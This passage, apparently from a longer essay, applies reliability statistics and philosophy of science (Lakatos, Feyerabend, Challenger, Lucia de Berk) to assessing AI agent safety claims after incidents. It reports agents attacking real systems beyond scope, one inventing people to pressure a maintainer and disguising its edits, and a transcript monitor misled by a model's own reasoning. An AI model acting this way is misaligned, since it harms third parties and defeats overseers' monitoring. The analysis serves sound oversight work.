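Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 2 per 100,000, while four in 481 million is less than 1 per 100 million. The second rate is some 2,500 times lower, although the models' behaviour is the same in both. The wider search is useful for finding missed incidents, but dividing by 481 million would be misleading because most of the added transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system. The numerator is debatable too, because the incident with Claude Opus 4.7 consisted of four separate runs against the same target,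 which makes seven runs across the four incidents.

Finding all four known incidents is some evidence that the wider search works. But a search that misses half of all incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. The test was also easier than a search for unknown incidents, because the people who designed it already knew what these four looked like.

The reasoning that leads a model to cause a failure can also make the failure harder to detect. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have caught the intrusions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning doesn't always help, though, because the monitor would probably have missed the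 internal research model's intrusion if that model had not written down the harm it had caused. A company therefore shouldn't assume that the failures it catches are a random sample of all its failures. For example, a monitor might catch 90% of careless deletions but miss almost all the deletions that the agent had justified in its reasoning.

### Testing again after a failure

When a failure turns out to be real, the company will normally fix the fault and want to restart its count, on the grounds that the fixed agent is a new system. The agent would then have to pass the original test again without credit for its earlier successes, which sounds strict, but restarting the count also discards the failure.

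Littlewood and Wright studied this problem after discussions about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The requirement was 99% confidence that the software would fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,602 demands without a failure. They point out that any system allowed to repeat the test indefinitely will eventually pass, even if nobody fixes a fault.

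Their alternative counts all demands and failures from the start of testing. One failure raises the required total to 6,635 demands, and two raise it to 8,402. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired software must complete another 5,635 demands, more than the original test required. If it comes on the last demand of the original test, the repaired software needs only 2,033 more.

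Littlewood and Wright were uneasy about that shorter second test, since failing a test ought to make the next one harder. They also thought that a bound on the failure rate was not quite what users needed, because being 99% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is much higher. They preferred to state the requirement as a prediction, such as a 99% probability of no failure in the next 46 demands. Meeting this requirement also takes 4,602 demands if nothing fails, but one failure raises the total to 9,229, so the second test is longer than the first even if the failure comes on the first test's last demand.

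The choice also matters for the invented company. After 300,000 sessions without a violation, the flat prior gives a 95% probability that the next 15,800 or so will also be free of violations. If the company had given customers that prediction as its promise, one confirmed failure would raise the total number of sessions needed to support it to about 608,000, compared with 474,000 to support the bound on the rate.

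These rules give no credit for the repair. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that nobody knows how much the fault contributed to the failure rate, and that the contributions of individual software faults vary by several orders of magnitude, so removing one might make almost no difference. They admit that the rules are not cautious enough in another way, because a repair can introduce a worse fault. This limitation is serious for AI agents. Correcting one permission check leaves most of the system unchanged, but retraining the model could change its behaviour in many situations, so the old quiet sessions may be weak evidence about the new model.

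### Starting from the least favourable prior

A company might object that a flat prior leaves out everything it learned before release. Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use that knowledge without inventing a complete prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the result from the least favourable one.

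Zhao and colleagues extended this method from records without failures to records with a few, using self-driving cars as their example. They assume that the assessor has some confidence that the system meets an engineering goal stricter than the claim, and can name the lowest realistic failure rate. They prove that the least favourable prior then puts all its probability on two rates.

Suppose the invented company can justify 80% confidence that its agent's rate is at most 1 in a million, and sets the floor at 1 in 10 million. For 300,000 sessions without a failure, the least favourable prior puts 0.8 on a rate of 1 in a million, the worst that still meets the goal. It puts the other 0.2 just above 1 in 100,000, where the claim is false but a quiet record is as likely as possible. The probability that the claim is true is then:

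0.8 × e^(−0.3) / (0.8 × e^(−0.3) + 0.2 × e^(−3)) = 0.98

After one confirmed failure, the 0.8 moves to the floor of 1 in 10 million, because a failure is least likely from an almost perfect agent. The probability that the claim is true drops to 0.44, and the company needs about 623,000 sessions in total to return to 95%. If the failure has only a 0.4 probability of being genuine, the probability that the claim is true is about 0.77, a weighted average of 0.98 (no failure) and 0.44 (one failure). The prior knowledge helps the company a great deal until a failure occurs, which removes most of the benefit.

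The result is sensitive to the floor. With a floor of 1 in 100 million, one failure would reduce the probability to 0.07. A failure therefore reduces confidence more when a company makes stronger claims about how safe its agent could be. This seems fair, but the assessor needs some evidence for the floor and must set it before the failure occurs.

The method can also require a very large amount of testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, applied it to Littlewood and Wright's prediction of 46 demands without a failure. They kept only a few facts about the flat prior and took the least favourable prior that fitted them. The number of demands required rose from 4,602 to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on which facts they kept. With some sets of beliefs, no number of later successes is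 enough after a single failure. This happens when the assessor's beliefs allow that every rate still plausible after the failure is too high for the claim. Such an assessor needs better evidence of a kind other than testing.

All of these methods begin with failures that someone has already classified. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by missing a danger or by braking for no reason. They find that records which don't distinguish between the two can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. They also note that events can be hard to classify. If the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't braked. A company faces the same difficulty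 when a permission check blocks its agent's command. But they assume that the final classifications are correct, so their model does not cover a report that is only 40% likely to be genuine.

### Lucia de Berk and the classification of incidents

Classifications are especially unreliable when the people making them already suspect someone. In 2003, a Dutch court convicted Lucia de Berk, a nurse, of murdering four patients and attempting to murder three. The next year, an appeal court raised the number of murders to seven. According to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence* (2022), gossip about her childhood and personality had made colleagues suspicious for months. At one children's hospital, all eight recorded incidents had occurred during her shifts, although she worked 142 of the 1,029 shifts. Investigators then looked for incidents on two wards of another hospital where she had worked.

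Henk Elffers, a law psychologist who advised the court on statistics, calculated that the probability of a nurse being present at so many incidents by chance was less than 1 in 342 million. Others later recalculated the probability from essentially the same counts.

| Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Elffers: each ward separately, results multiplied | 1 in 342 million |
| Gill and colleagues: Elffers' assumptions, all wards pooled | 1 in 3.8 million |
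| Meester and colleagues: first hospital left out, other two wards pooled | 1 in 263 |
| Meester and colleagues: first hospital left out, other two wards treated separately | 1 in 45 |
| Gill and colleagues: all wards pooled, incident rates vary between nurses | 1 in 49 |

Part of the difference arises because Elffers multiplied the three wards' probabilities and wrongly treated the product as the result of a single test. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008) shows why this fails. An ordinary nurse has roughly an even chance of matching the typical count on any one ward, so multiplying the probabilities for 100 wards would give a number small enough to look like proof of guilt.

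Elffers also used the first hospital's data twice, to identify de Berk as a suspect and then to test the suspicion. He tried to correct for this by multiplying that hospital's result by 27, the number of nurses on the ward. Meester and colleagues reply that he could equally have multiplied by the number of nurses in the hospital or the country. They compare the case to a lottery, in which whoever wins had a very small chance of winning. Their own calculation therefore leaves out the data that prompted the suspicion.

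A regulator could make the same mistake with AI companies. Suppose 20 companies run agents with a true rate of 1 violation per million sessions, a tenth of the rate they claim. If each company runs 300,000 sessions, about five will have at least one violation. If the regulator investigates those five because of their violations, it cannot use the same violations as fresh evidence that these companies are worse than the other fifteen.

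Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, questioned the assumption that all nurses encounter incidents equally often. Some nurses, for example, call a doctor sooner than others. De Berk had 14 incidents in 201 shifts, while an average nurse would have had about three. If nurses' incident rates follow an exponential distribution, the probability of a nurse having 14 or more incidents in that many shifts is 1 in 49. Nobody had tested whether the rates follow this distribution, and it allows for quite large differences between nurses. But the calculation shows how much of the original result depended on ignoring such differences.

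These recalculations don't correct the counts. Gill and colleagues report that investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts, relabelled others without clear reasons, and relied heavily on the memories of people who knew whom they suspected. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), several medical experts explicitly cited her presence as a reason to classify an incident as inexplicable and therefore suspicious. The apparent link between her presence and suspicious incidents was therefore partly a result of how the incidents were classified. The comparison with earlier years was also faulty. The children's ward had recorded no incidents the year before, but an even larger number the year before that, under a different ward name that the hospital director did not mention. A court acquitted de Berk at a retrial in 2010.

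The same thing could happen after a wiped database gets wide publicity. If reviewers blame the agent for any unexplained loss while it is connected, but call similar losses elsewhere disk faults, they will find that losses cluster around the agent. A company convinced that its agent is safe can produce the opposite pattern by checking for a wrong label only when the agent is under suspicion. To prevent both, the company should define "unauthorised deletion" before collecting cases, then collect every data loss in the period, including those where no agent was connected. Reviewers should judge whether each loss was authorised using a file that does not reveal whether a person, a script or the agent sent the command.

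## Lakatos's test for explanations that save the claim

A company that blames a wiped database on a wrong label may have found the real cause, or it may be protecting a safety claim it should give up. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed telling the difference by asking what the explanation predicts beyond the failure it was meant to explain.

In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Lakatos describes science as a competition between research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters agree not to give up when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme, these were the laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Supporters may instead change the programme's protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, such as the number of planets or the accuracy of a telescope.

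Lakatos called a change to the belt theoretically progressive if the new version predicts a novel fact that the old one did not. The change is also empirically progressive if observers then confirm at least one such prediction. A programme whose changes are neither is degenerating.

People usually call an amendment ad hoc when it protects a claim from one anomaly and makes no new testable predictions. Lakatos distinguished this from two other faults. He wrote about science, so the examples from the wiped database apply his scheme to products.

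| Sense of "ad hoc" | Lakatos's definition | In the case of the wiped database |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The change predicts nothing new | "Something in the customer's setup confused the agent" |
| 2 | The change predicts something new, but no such prediction has been confirmed | "The label was wrong", when nobody has found a wrong label |
| 3 | The change does not follow from the programme's own plan for solving problems, even if its predictions succeed | A rule that stops the agent from deleting any database with this customer's file name |

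The rule in the last row would work, and a test would confirm it. But it is unrelated to the company's reason for thinking the agent respects limits, so it gives no grounds for confidence about the next customer.

### Neptune and Mercury

When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier kept the hard core, added an eighth planet to the belt, and calculated where that planet should be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle looked for it from the Berlin Observatory and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. The sighting was independent of the Uranus data that had prompted Le Verrier's hypothesis, and without his hypothesis nobody would have expected a planet there.

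Mercury's orbit posed a similar problem. Its closest point to the sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Le Verrier's proposed planet, Vulcan, was not ad hoc in the first sense, because a planet so close to the sun should sometimes cross the sun's face. In 1859, a country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault reported seeing such a crossing. Later observers could not confirm it, which made Vulcan ad hoc in the second sense.

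Other astronomers were willing to change the core. In 1894, Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, which matches Mercury's observed orbit. The change also affects the moon's orbit, and a better theory of the moon's motion later ruled it out. Lakatos thought Mercury's orbit was only one of many unsolved difficulties for Newton's theory until 1915, when Einstein's theory explained it and so turned it into a refutation.

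Lakatos also invented a story about a planet that strays from its predicted path. A physicist blames an unseen second planet and gets money for a larger telescope, which finds nothing. He then suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet and sends up a satellite, which finds no cloud. Next he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments and sends up another, which finds no field. Each suggestion is testable, and a reviewer who saw only that one could reasonably approve it, but the series is degenerating because every suggestion fails its test. A company could likewise blame the label, then the log, then the deletion tool. Reviewers therefore need a list of the explanations that have already failed.

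### Why vague amendments lose credibility

Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, puts this reasoning in terms of probability. He treats a theory and its auxiliary assumptions as one package and asks how probable the observation was under that package before anyone adjusted the package to fit.

An unseen planet of unknown mass could shift Mercury's orbit by many different amounts, so "Newton plus Vulcan" spreads its probability over a wide range. Costa gives Vulcan's effect a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 arcseconds per century, and puts the measurement error at 0.5. The observed 43 then has a probability density of about 0.002. Einstein's theory gives about 43 with no adjustable number, so the density under it is about 0.8, which favours Einstein by about 400 to 1.

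The failed search for Vulcan is much stronger evidence against it. Costa represents decades of empty observations as a measurement that puts Vulcan's effect at zero, with a standard deviation of 5. The density under "Newton plus Vulcan" then falls to about 1.1 × 10^−18 (he prints 1.3 × 10^−18), and the ratio rises to about 7 × 10^17 to 1. The exact ratio isn't reliable because it depends so much on the standard deviation. Using 10 instead of 5 would reduce it to about 1.8 million to 1, which still counts heavily against Vulcan.

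For Neptune, Costa compares a theory with an extra planet to one that treats the errors in Uranus's position as noise. The ratio of their probabilities is:

B = (1 + λ)^(−1/2) × exp(½ × λ/(1 + λ) × z²)

Here z measures how well the errors match the pattern that a planet in the proposed place would cause, and λ grows with the range of effects the planet was allowed to have. The first factor therefore penalizes flexibility. With λ at 99, a poor match (z = 1) makes the extra planet about six times less credible than noise, while a close match (z = 5) makes it about 24,000 times more credible.

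The same penalty applies to the wiped database. Suppose 50 equally likely faults in a customer's setup could mislead the agent. If the explanation is "something in the setup was wrong", there is a 1 in 50 chance of finding that the label was the problem. If it is "the label was wrong", that finding is nearly certain. So if the company names the label before anyone looks, the finding supports its explanation about 50 times as much as it would have supported the vague one.

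This penalty is less automatic than Costa says. If a company names the label after seeing the records, its explanation fits perfectly and has nothing left to adjust. The penalty then has to come from the explanation's low prior, because the label was only one of 50 possible faults, and the company has to be honest about that prior. Costa's account also treats old evidence differently from Lakatos's. Bayes' rule gives a theory credit for explaining known facts, whereas Lakatos, at least in 1970, wanted new ones. His stricter rule is easier to enforce in an incident review, because the date on a written prediction is easier to check than a prior.

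### Three replies to a counterexample

An explanation can also save a claim by changing what the claim means. Lakatos studied this in *Proofs and Refutations*, an imaginary classroom discussion first published in 1963 and 1964 and then as a book in 1976. The class is discussing Leonhard Euler's theorem that, for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then a student describes a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, for which 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

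One response is monster-barring, in which a student redefines "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube. The theorem's wording stays the same, but it now covers fewer solids. The company is monster-barring if it decides after the complaint that deleting a database with a test label never counts as "unauthorised".

A more open response, exception-barring, is to accept the counterexample and restrict the theorem, for example to convex solids. The restriction is visible, but it may exclude too much or too little because the student chose it without finding out why the hollow cube fails. The claim "The agent respects limits, except when a label is wrong" is restricted in the same way. It doesn't address missing labels, out-of-date labels, or two databases with the same name.

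Lakatos preferred lemma-incorporation, which means finding the step of the proof that failed and making it a condition of the theorem. In this proof, one imagines the solid as a thin rubber surface, cuts out one face, and stretches the rest flat. This is impossible for the hollow cube, because its surface is in two separate pieces. The class therefore restricts the theorem to solids whose surface can be stretched flat in this way. The same condition excludes a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, although the hollow in the cube and the hole through the frame look like quite different exceptions.

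In the company's case, the corresponding step might be "the agent can tell which databases are live". If the claim includes this condition, it excludes cases with a wrong label, a missing label or a duplicate name, all for the same reason. The company can then test the condition directly, and customers can check whether it holds for them.

### Questions to ask about the wrong label

A developer can ask whether the explanation makes a testable prediction, whether anyone has tested that prediction, and whether the explanation narrows the safety claim without anyone acknowledging the change.

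The explanation that the label was wrong does well on the first question. It predicts that the hosting company's records will show that the live database was labeled as a test database when the agent deleted it. But the explanation was designed to fit this incident, so a prediction about other incidents is more valuable. Suppose one customer database in 20 has a wrong label. If labels have nothing to do with deletions, about one in 20 of the agent's other attempts to delete live data should involve a wrong label. If wrong labels are the main cause, most of those attempts should involve one. The company can check this by searching its blocked and reversed deletions.

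Until it does, the second answer is "no", and the label is a hypothesis. A "yes" should also come with a note of which part of the explanation the company checked. Before Anthropic published its July 2026 explanation of its models' intrusions, it had checked the configuration error behind them but not the part about what the models believed, which it later withdrew.

The third question is how much the new claim still covers. If the company now claims that the agent respects limits *when labels are correct*, it has excluded the 5% of databases with wrong labels. If label errors are independent, about 64% of customers with 20 databases will have at least one that the new claim doesn't cover, and they won't know this unless the company tells them.

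### The dispute over AISI's tests

The companies' response to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026 is a harder case because their explanation was true. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI had run one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure a software maintainer into accepting its malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

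Both companies pointed to the test conditions. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and actions. OpenAI (2026) said that these configurations "did not reflect ordinary deployment" and that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Mythos 5 and OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol deceived cybersecurity tests* reported that Anthropic said the conditions were "not representative of any of our production models". Anthropic also promised its own investigation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI’s agents created fake online profiles to target real people* described this as an attempt to shift blame to AISI.

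AISI agreed with much of what the companies said. It wrote that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", that it couldn't say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, and that there was no clear sign of it outside testing. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted scope. But AISI said this didn't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed for the intended solution and still went outside that scope.

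Whether the test conditions matter depends on the claim. If a company claims that its released product, with its safeguards, will not attack strangers, a test without the safeguards is weak evidence about that claim. If it claims that the model itself respects limits, testing without safeguards is useful because they would hide the model's tendencies. "The test was unrepresentative" is a shrinking amendment when a company uses it to switch, without saying so, from a claim about the model to a claim about the product.

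Lakatos offers a way to investigate the conditions instead of arguing about them. A claim about what causes what usually assumes that no other relevant factor is at work, which philosophers call a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") clause. *The replication crisis is less of a “crisis” in Lakatos’ philosophy* (Rubin, 2025) quotes Lakatos's advice to test such a clause severely by naming the other factors that might be at work and testing each one. Rubin writes about psychology, where a 2015 project rated only 39% of the effects from 100 studies as replicable. Some psychologists explain such failures by "hidden moderators", unnoticed differences between the original study and the repeat. Although Rubin thinks Lakatos's followers can welcome these explanations because they help to develop a theory, a moderator can't be used to make predictions until someone identifies it.

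The companies' explanation names at least four factors, and later work tested most of them.

One explanation that would save the claim is that the permissive setting as a whole caused the behaviour. If the setting were enough, other models should have behaved similarly in the same exercise. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of the remaining 44. Weaker models may have lacked the skill. The runs were also not fully independent, since some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Replays avoid this problem. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. So the setting was not enough to cause the behaviour without something particular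 to Mythos 5.

The lack of instructions about the internet clearly mattered. In Järviniemi and colleagues' replays of the incident, Mythos 5 attacked far less often when its notes included an instruction not to. This supports the companies' explanation, although the original prompt did address scope. OpenAI says it identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds.

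The missing safeguards are the third factor. Anthropic tested its safeguards on the three similar intrusions it had disclosed in July. Anthropic reports that the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and that the filter on its coding product's automatic mode would have blocked two. This is the best evidence for the companies' side, because it confirms a prediction that could have failed. But Anthropic ran the test on its own products, and the intrusions were not the ones AISI saw. For the AISI incident, The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports only Anthropic's statement that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, and flagging an action is weaker than preventing it.

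The test concerns the last factor. If the failures happened only in hacking exercises, they should disappear in ordinary work. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 impossible software and data tasks, the failures were less dramatic but still occurred.

Anthropic had already given up the broad version of its defence by then. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In October, it said the underlying failures were "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents like these". Its August statement therefore seems to have described the test fairly but explained only part of the result. In the same statement, OpenAI gave a riskier explanation for another incident, saying that a model had attacked a real website after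 "mistaking it to be part of the simulated environment". Anthropic had said nearly the same about its own models and withdrew the explanation after testing. OpenAI's statement describes no such test.

Critics of AI companies have to be consistent too. A rate of nine in 43 under permissive conditions doesn't estimate what customers will experience, and a clean result under those conditions wouldn't have either. But if a company cites good results from tests without safeguards as evidence about its model, it can't reasonably reject bad results from the same kind of test.

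### The Shuttle's O-rings

A series of amendments can end badly even if each one passes review. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission under William Rogers traced the accident to a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters, where hot gas had leaked past two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, each 0.28 inches thick. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings at all.

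The commission's report of June 1986 records how that expectation changed.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How NASA and the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Flights continued |
| February 1984 | More erosion of primary rings | They calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches; a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
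| January 1985, at 53°F | Soot had passed the primary ring in two joints, and heat had reached a secondary ring | Thiokol said that cold made leaks more likely and the next flight might leak too, but judged this acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the secondary ring had lost 0.032 inches | NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each later flight |

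Applying Lakatos's test to this history is an interpretation that the commission did not make. The 1984 amendment was not ad hoc in the first sense, because it gave a maximum for damage that engineers could check against the rings they recovered. After the April 1985 flight, they found nearly twice that maximum. That should have counted as a failed prediction, but flights continued because of confidence in the secondary ring. The original claim that gas would not damage the rings had shrunk to a claim that at least one ring would survive. Yet NASA had reclassified the joint in December 1982 because it could no longer count on the secondary ring as a backup.

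In an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman, one of its members, attacked this reasoning. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because erosion reached about a third of a ring's radius, and a ring failed in tests only when cut to a full radius. Feynman replied that a bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it was built to carry without damage. The ring that failed in April 1985 had eroded by more than its 0.14-inch radius.

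Feynman also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss by then was about 22% by the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 4,000 by management's.

The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. Their managers overruled them, and Challenger took off at 36°F. The discussion of temperature had concentrated on flights with damage to the O-rings in the joints between booster segments. Those flights had launched on both warm and cold days, so the pattern was hard to see. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above and on all four of the colder launches.

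After nine years of research, the sociologist Diane Vaughan reported in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA and Thiokol had mostly followed their own rules, reviewing each new sign of damage and formally accepting the risk. She called the result the normalisation of deviance, because people came to treat departures from the design as normal. She argued that managers had not knowingly gambled. The warnings also looked weaker at the time than they do now, since flights with no damage often followed flights with some.

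Vaughan and Feynman disagree about how much the people involved should have seen, but her account is in some ways more worrying for an AI company. If nobody broke the rules, honest reviewers could repeat the pattern by comparing each incident only with the last accepted one. Suppose an agent overwrote a test file, later a live file with a backup, and then a live file without one. Each incident would be only slightly worse than the one before, and reviewers would see the total change only if they compared each new version of the claim with the first.

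### Where the test falls short

Lakatos judged series of theories, often long after the event. He denied that anyone could tell at once whether a programme was finished, because a degenerating programme may recover, as Prout's hypothesis eventually did in modified form. He therefore allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme if they admitted its poor record. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit does not forbid anything.

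Astronomers can be that patient. Le Verrier's search for Vulcan took up some observers' time, but nobody's safety depended on the planet's existence. A safety claim is a single statement that customers rely on today, and they are the ones harmed if the developer takes ten years to find out that its explanations were wrong.

Lakatos's conditions for giving up a theory also fit safety claims poorly. As Rubin summarises them, a theory counts as falsified only when a new one accounts for the old one's successes and makes predictions that were improbable under the old one, and some of those predictions are confirmed. A company can't wait for this, because it may have to withdraw the claim that its agent respects limits before anyone has a better account of how the agent behaves. For the same reason, a company should never treat a safety claim as a hard core. Its engineers may reasonably stay committed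 to a general approach, such as training agents to follow users' instructions, through several failures, but the claim about how often the agent deletes data has to be open to refutation from the start.

Even a successful prediction may not save the claim, because an agent that worked from a wrong label might have deleted the database with a correct label too.

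## Feyerabend's case for pursuing rival explanations

An explanation that fits every known fact about an incident can still be false or incomplete, and people satisfied with it have little reason to look for another. Paul Feyerabend (1924–1994), a philosopher from Vienna who taught at Berkeley, argued that scientists should develop rivals even to theories that seem faultless, and should keep working on theories that the evidence seems to refute. Either recommendation alone could prevent scientists from ever settling anything, but he thought each made the other workable.

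### Keeping a theory despite contrary facts

In *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), Feyerabend defines the principle of tenacity as the advice to choose the theory that promises the most fruitful results and stick to it even if it faces considerable difficulties. The principle covers theories that the data already contradict. He had been much stricter in a 1962 essay, where he demanded that scientists abandon a theory as soon as a test fails to produce the predicted result.

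One of Feyerabend's reasons for tenacity is that theories can improve until they explain the facts that once counted against them. Another is that experiments go wrong. When the American physicist Dayton Miller repeated a famous experiment on the speed of light, his results seemed to contradict Einstein's theory of relativity, and it took about 25 years to explain them satisfactorily. The other sciences needed to test a theory can also be underdeveloped. Astronomers tested Copernicus's system with telescopes before anyone properly understood how the eye perceives an image through a lens, so a mismatch between the system and their observations could have come from the optics.

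The third edition of Feyerabend's *Against Method* (1993) gives the example of Isaac Barrow, Newton's teacher at Cambridge. Barrow accepted Kepler's rule that an object at the focus of a lens should look infinitely far away, but he knew such objects often look closer through the lens than to the naked eye. In 1669, he published this difficulty and said it would not make him give up the theory. Feyerabend thinks scientists more often forget such difficulties and carry on as if the theory had no faults. A company that follows Barrow's example can keep investigating its safety claim, but it has to publish the reports that count against it.

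### Inventing rivals

Feyerabend argues that if contrary facts cannot remove a theory, a better theory has to. Rivals make a theory's difficulties easier to see and suggest ways to solve them, and once a rival becomes the most promising option, even the principle of tenacity favours switching to it. Scientists therefore need a supply of incompatible theories, and Feyerabend calls the advice to develop them the principle of proliferation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, he wanted as many alternatives as possible to maximise the chances of falsifying existing theories.

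He had already defended this idea in "How to Be a Good Empiricist" (1963), parts of which he reused in *Against Method*. He argued against the consistency condition, the requirement that a new theory agree with well-confirmed older ones. Newton's theory fails this condition because it contradicts Galileo's claim that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate. In Newton's theory, the acceleration depends on the distance from the earth's centre. Between the top and the foot of a 45-metre tower, it differs by about 14 parts in a million, far too little for Galileo to measure. Both theories fitted his measurements, so rejecting Newton's for contradicting Galileo's would have favoured the older theory only because it came first. A company makes the same mistake if it dismisses an explanation of an incident for contradicting the one it has already published.

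Feyerabend also made a bolder claim, that investigators can recognise some refuting facts only with the help of a rival theory.

### Brownian motion

Feyerabend's main example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in water that the botanist Robert Brown described in 1828. The second law of thermodynamics, in its classical form, implies that no process can take heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn all of it into work without any other effect. A particle that keeps pushing through water, powered only by the water's heat, does this, so Brownian motion refutes the law in its strict form. But Feyerabend argued that nobody could have established the refutation by studying the particles with classical thermodynamics alone.

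Sirtes and Oberheim reconstruct his argument in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*. A direct refutation would require measuring the particle's exact path, to calculate the energy it gained and the energy it used pushing through the water. It would also require measuring the heat the water lost, to show that the amounts matched. Neither measurement was possible. No thermometer could have detected the heat loss, because a particle's average kinetic energy at room temperature is about 6 × 10^−21 joules, and warming a milligram of water by a millionth of a degree takes about 700 billion times as much.

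Defenders of the classical law could therefore attribute the motion to other causes. Sigmund Exner suggested that heat or light set up small currents in the liquid, and others proposed surface tension or electrical forces. Defenders could also say that thermodynamics did not apply to the motion.

In 1905, Einstein approached the problem from a rival theory, the kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules. If molecules constantly strike a suspended particle, it should drift by a predictable amount:

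average of x² = kTt / (3πηr)

Here x is the distance the particle moves along one direction in time t, T is the absolute temperature, η is the liquid's viscosity, r is the particle's radius, and k is Boltzmann's constant. For a particle a thousandth of a millimetre wide in water at 17°C, the typical distance is about 0.8 thousandths of a millimetre after one second and 6 thousandths after a minute. An experimenter can test the formula by recording where particles are at regular intervals, without following their exact paths or measuring any heat.

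Jean Perrin confirmed Einstein's predictions between 1908 and 1911. Physicists then restricted the classical law to systems large enough for such fluctuations to be negligible, and even Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent of atomic theory, accepted that the law had limits. Scientists had known about the jiggling for almost 80 years before Einstein made his predictions, but the kinetic theory gave them a reason to measure the drift and a number to compare with the result.

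### Laymon's criticism

Laymon, in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts* (1977), denies that anyone needed a rival theory to refute the second law of thermodynamics. His evidence is a series of experiments that Louis Georges Gouy began publishing in 1888. Gouy varied possible outside causes of Brownian motion and found that they made no difference. Without appealing to atoms, he concluded that the energy did not come from outside the liquid, which contradicts the second law.

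Couvalis (1988), in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion*, replies that the law was not refuted until experiments confirmed the kinetic theory's predictions. Gouy could exclude only the energy sources he knew about, and an unknown one might have been responsible. Physicists did not discover X-rays until 1895, for example. Sirtes and Oberheim add that Gouy already believed in atoms and used models from the kinetic theory, so he depended on the rival theory after all. They also point out that Henri Poincaré discussed Gouy's results in 1904 and still thought nothing had proved the classical principles wrong.

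The argument about Gouy's beliefs is the weakest of these. His beliefs may explain why he ran the experiments, but someone who rejected atoms could have repeated them and reached the same conclusion. Poincaré's hesitation is better evidence that the experiments had not settled the question. But another experiment of the same kind might have settled it, so Feyerabend's claim that a rival was necessary remains doubtful.

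It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a successful rival can add support to the experimental descriptions that refute a theory, and Laymon accepts a version of it. Currents of unknown strength could have produced almost any amount of drift, just as Vulcan could have had almost any effect on Mercury. Einstein's formula gave a definite figure, so a close match with the measured drift favoured his explanation.

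### Giving the unwelcome explanation its own investigators

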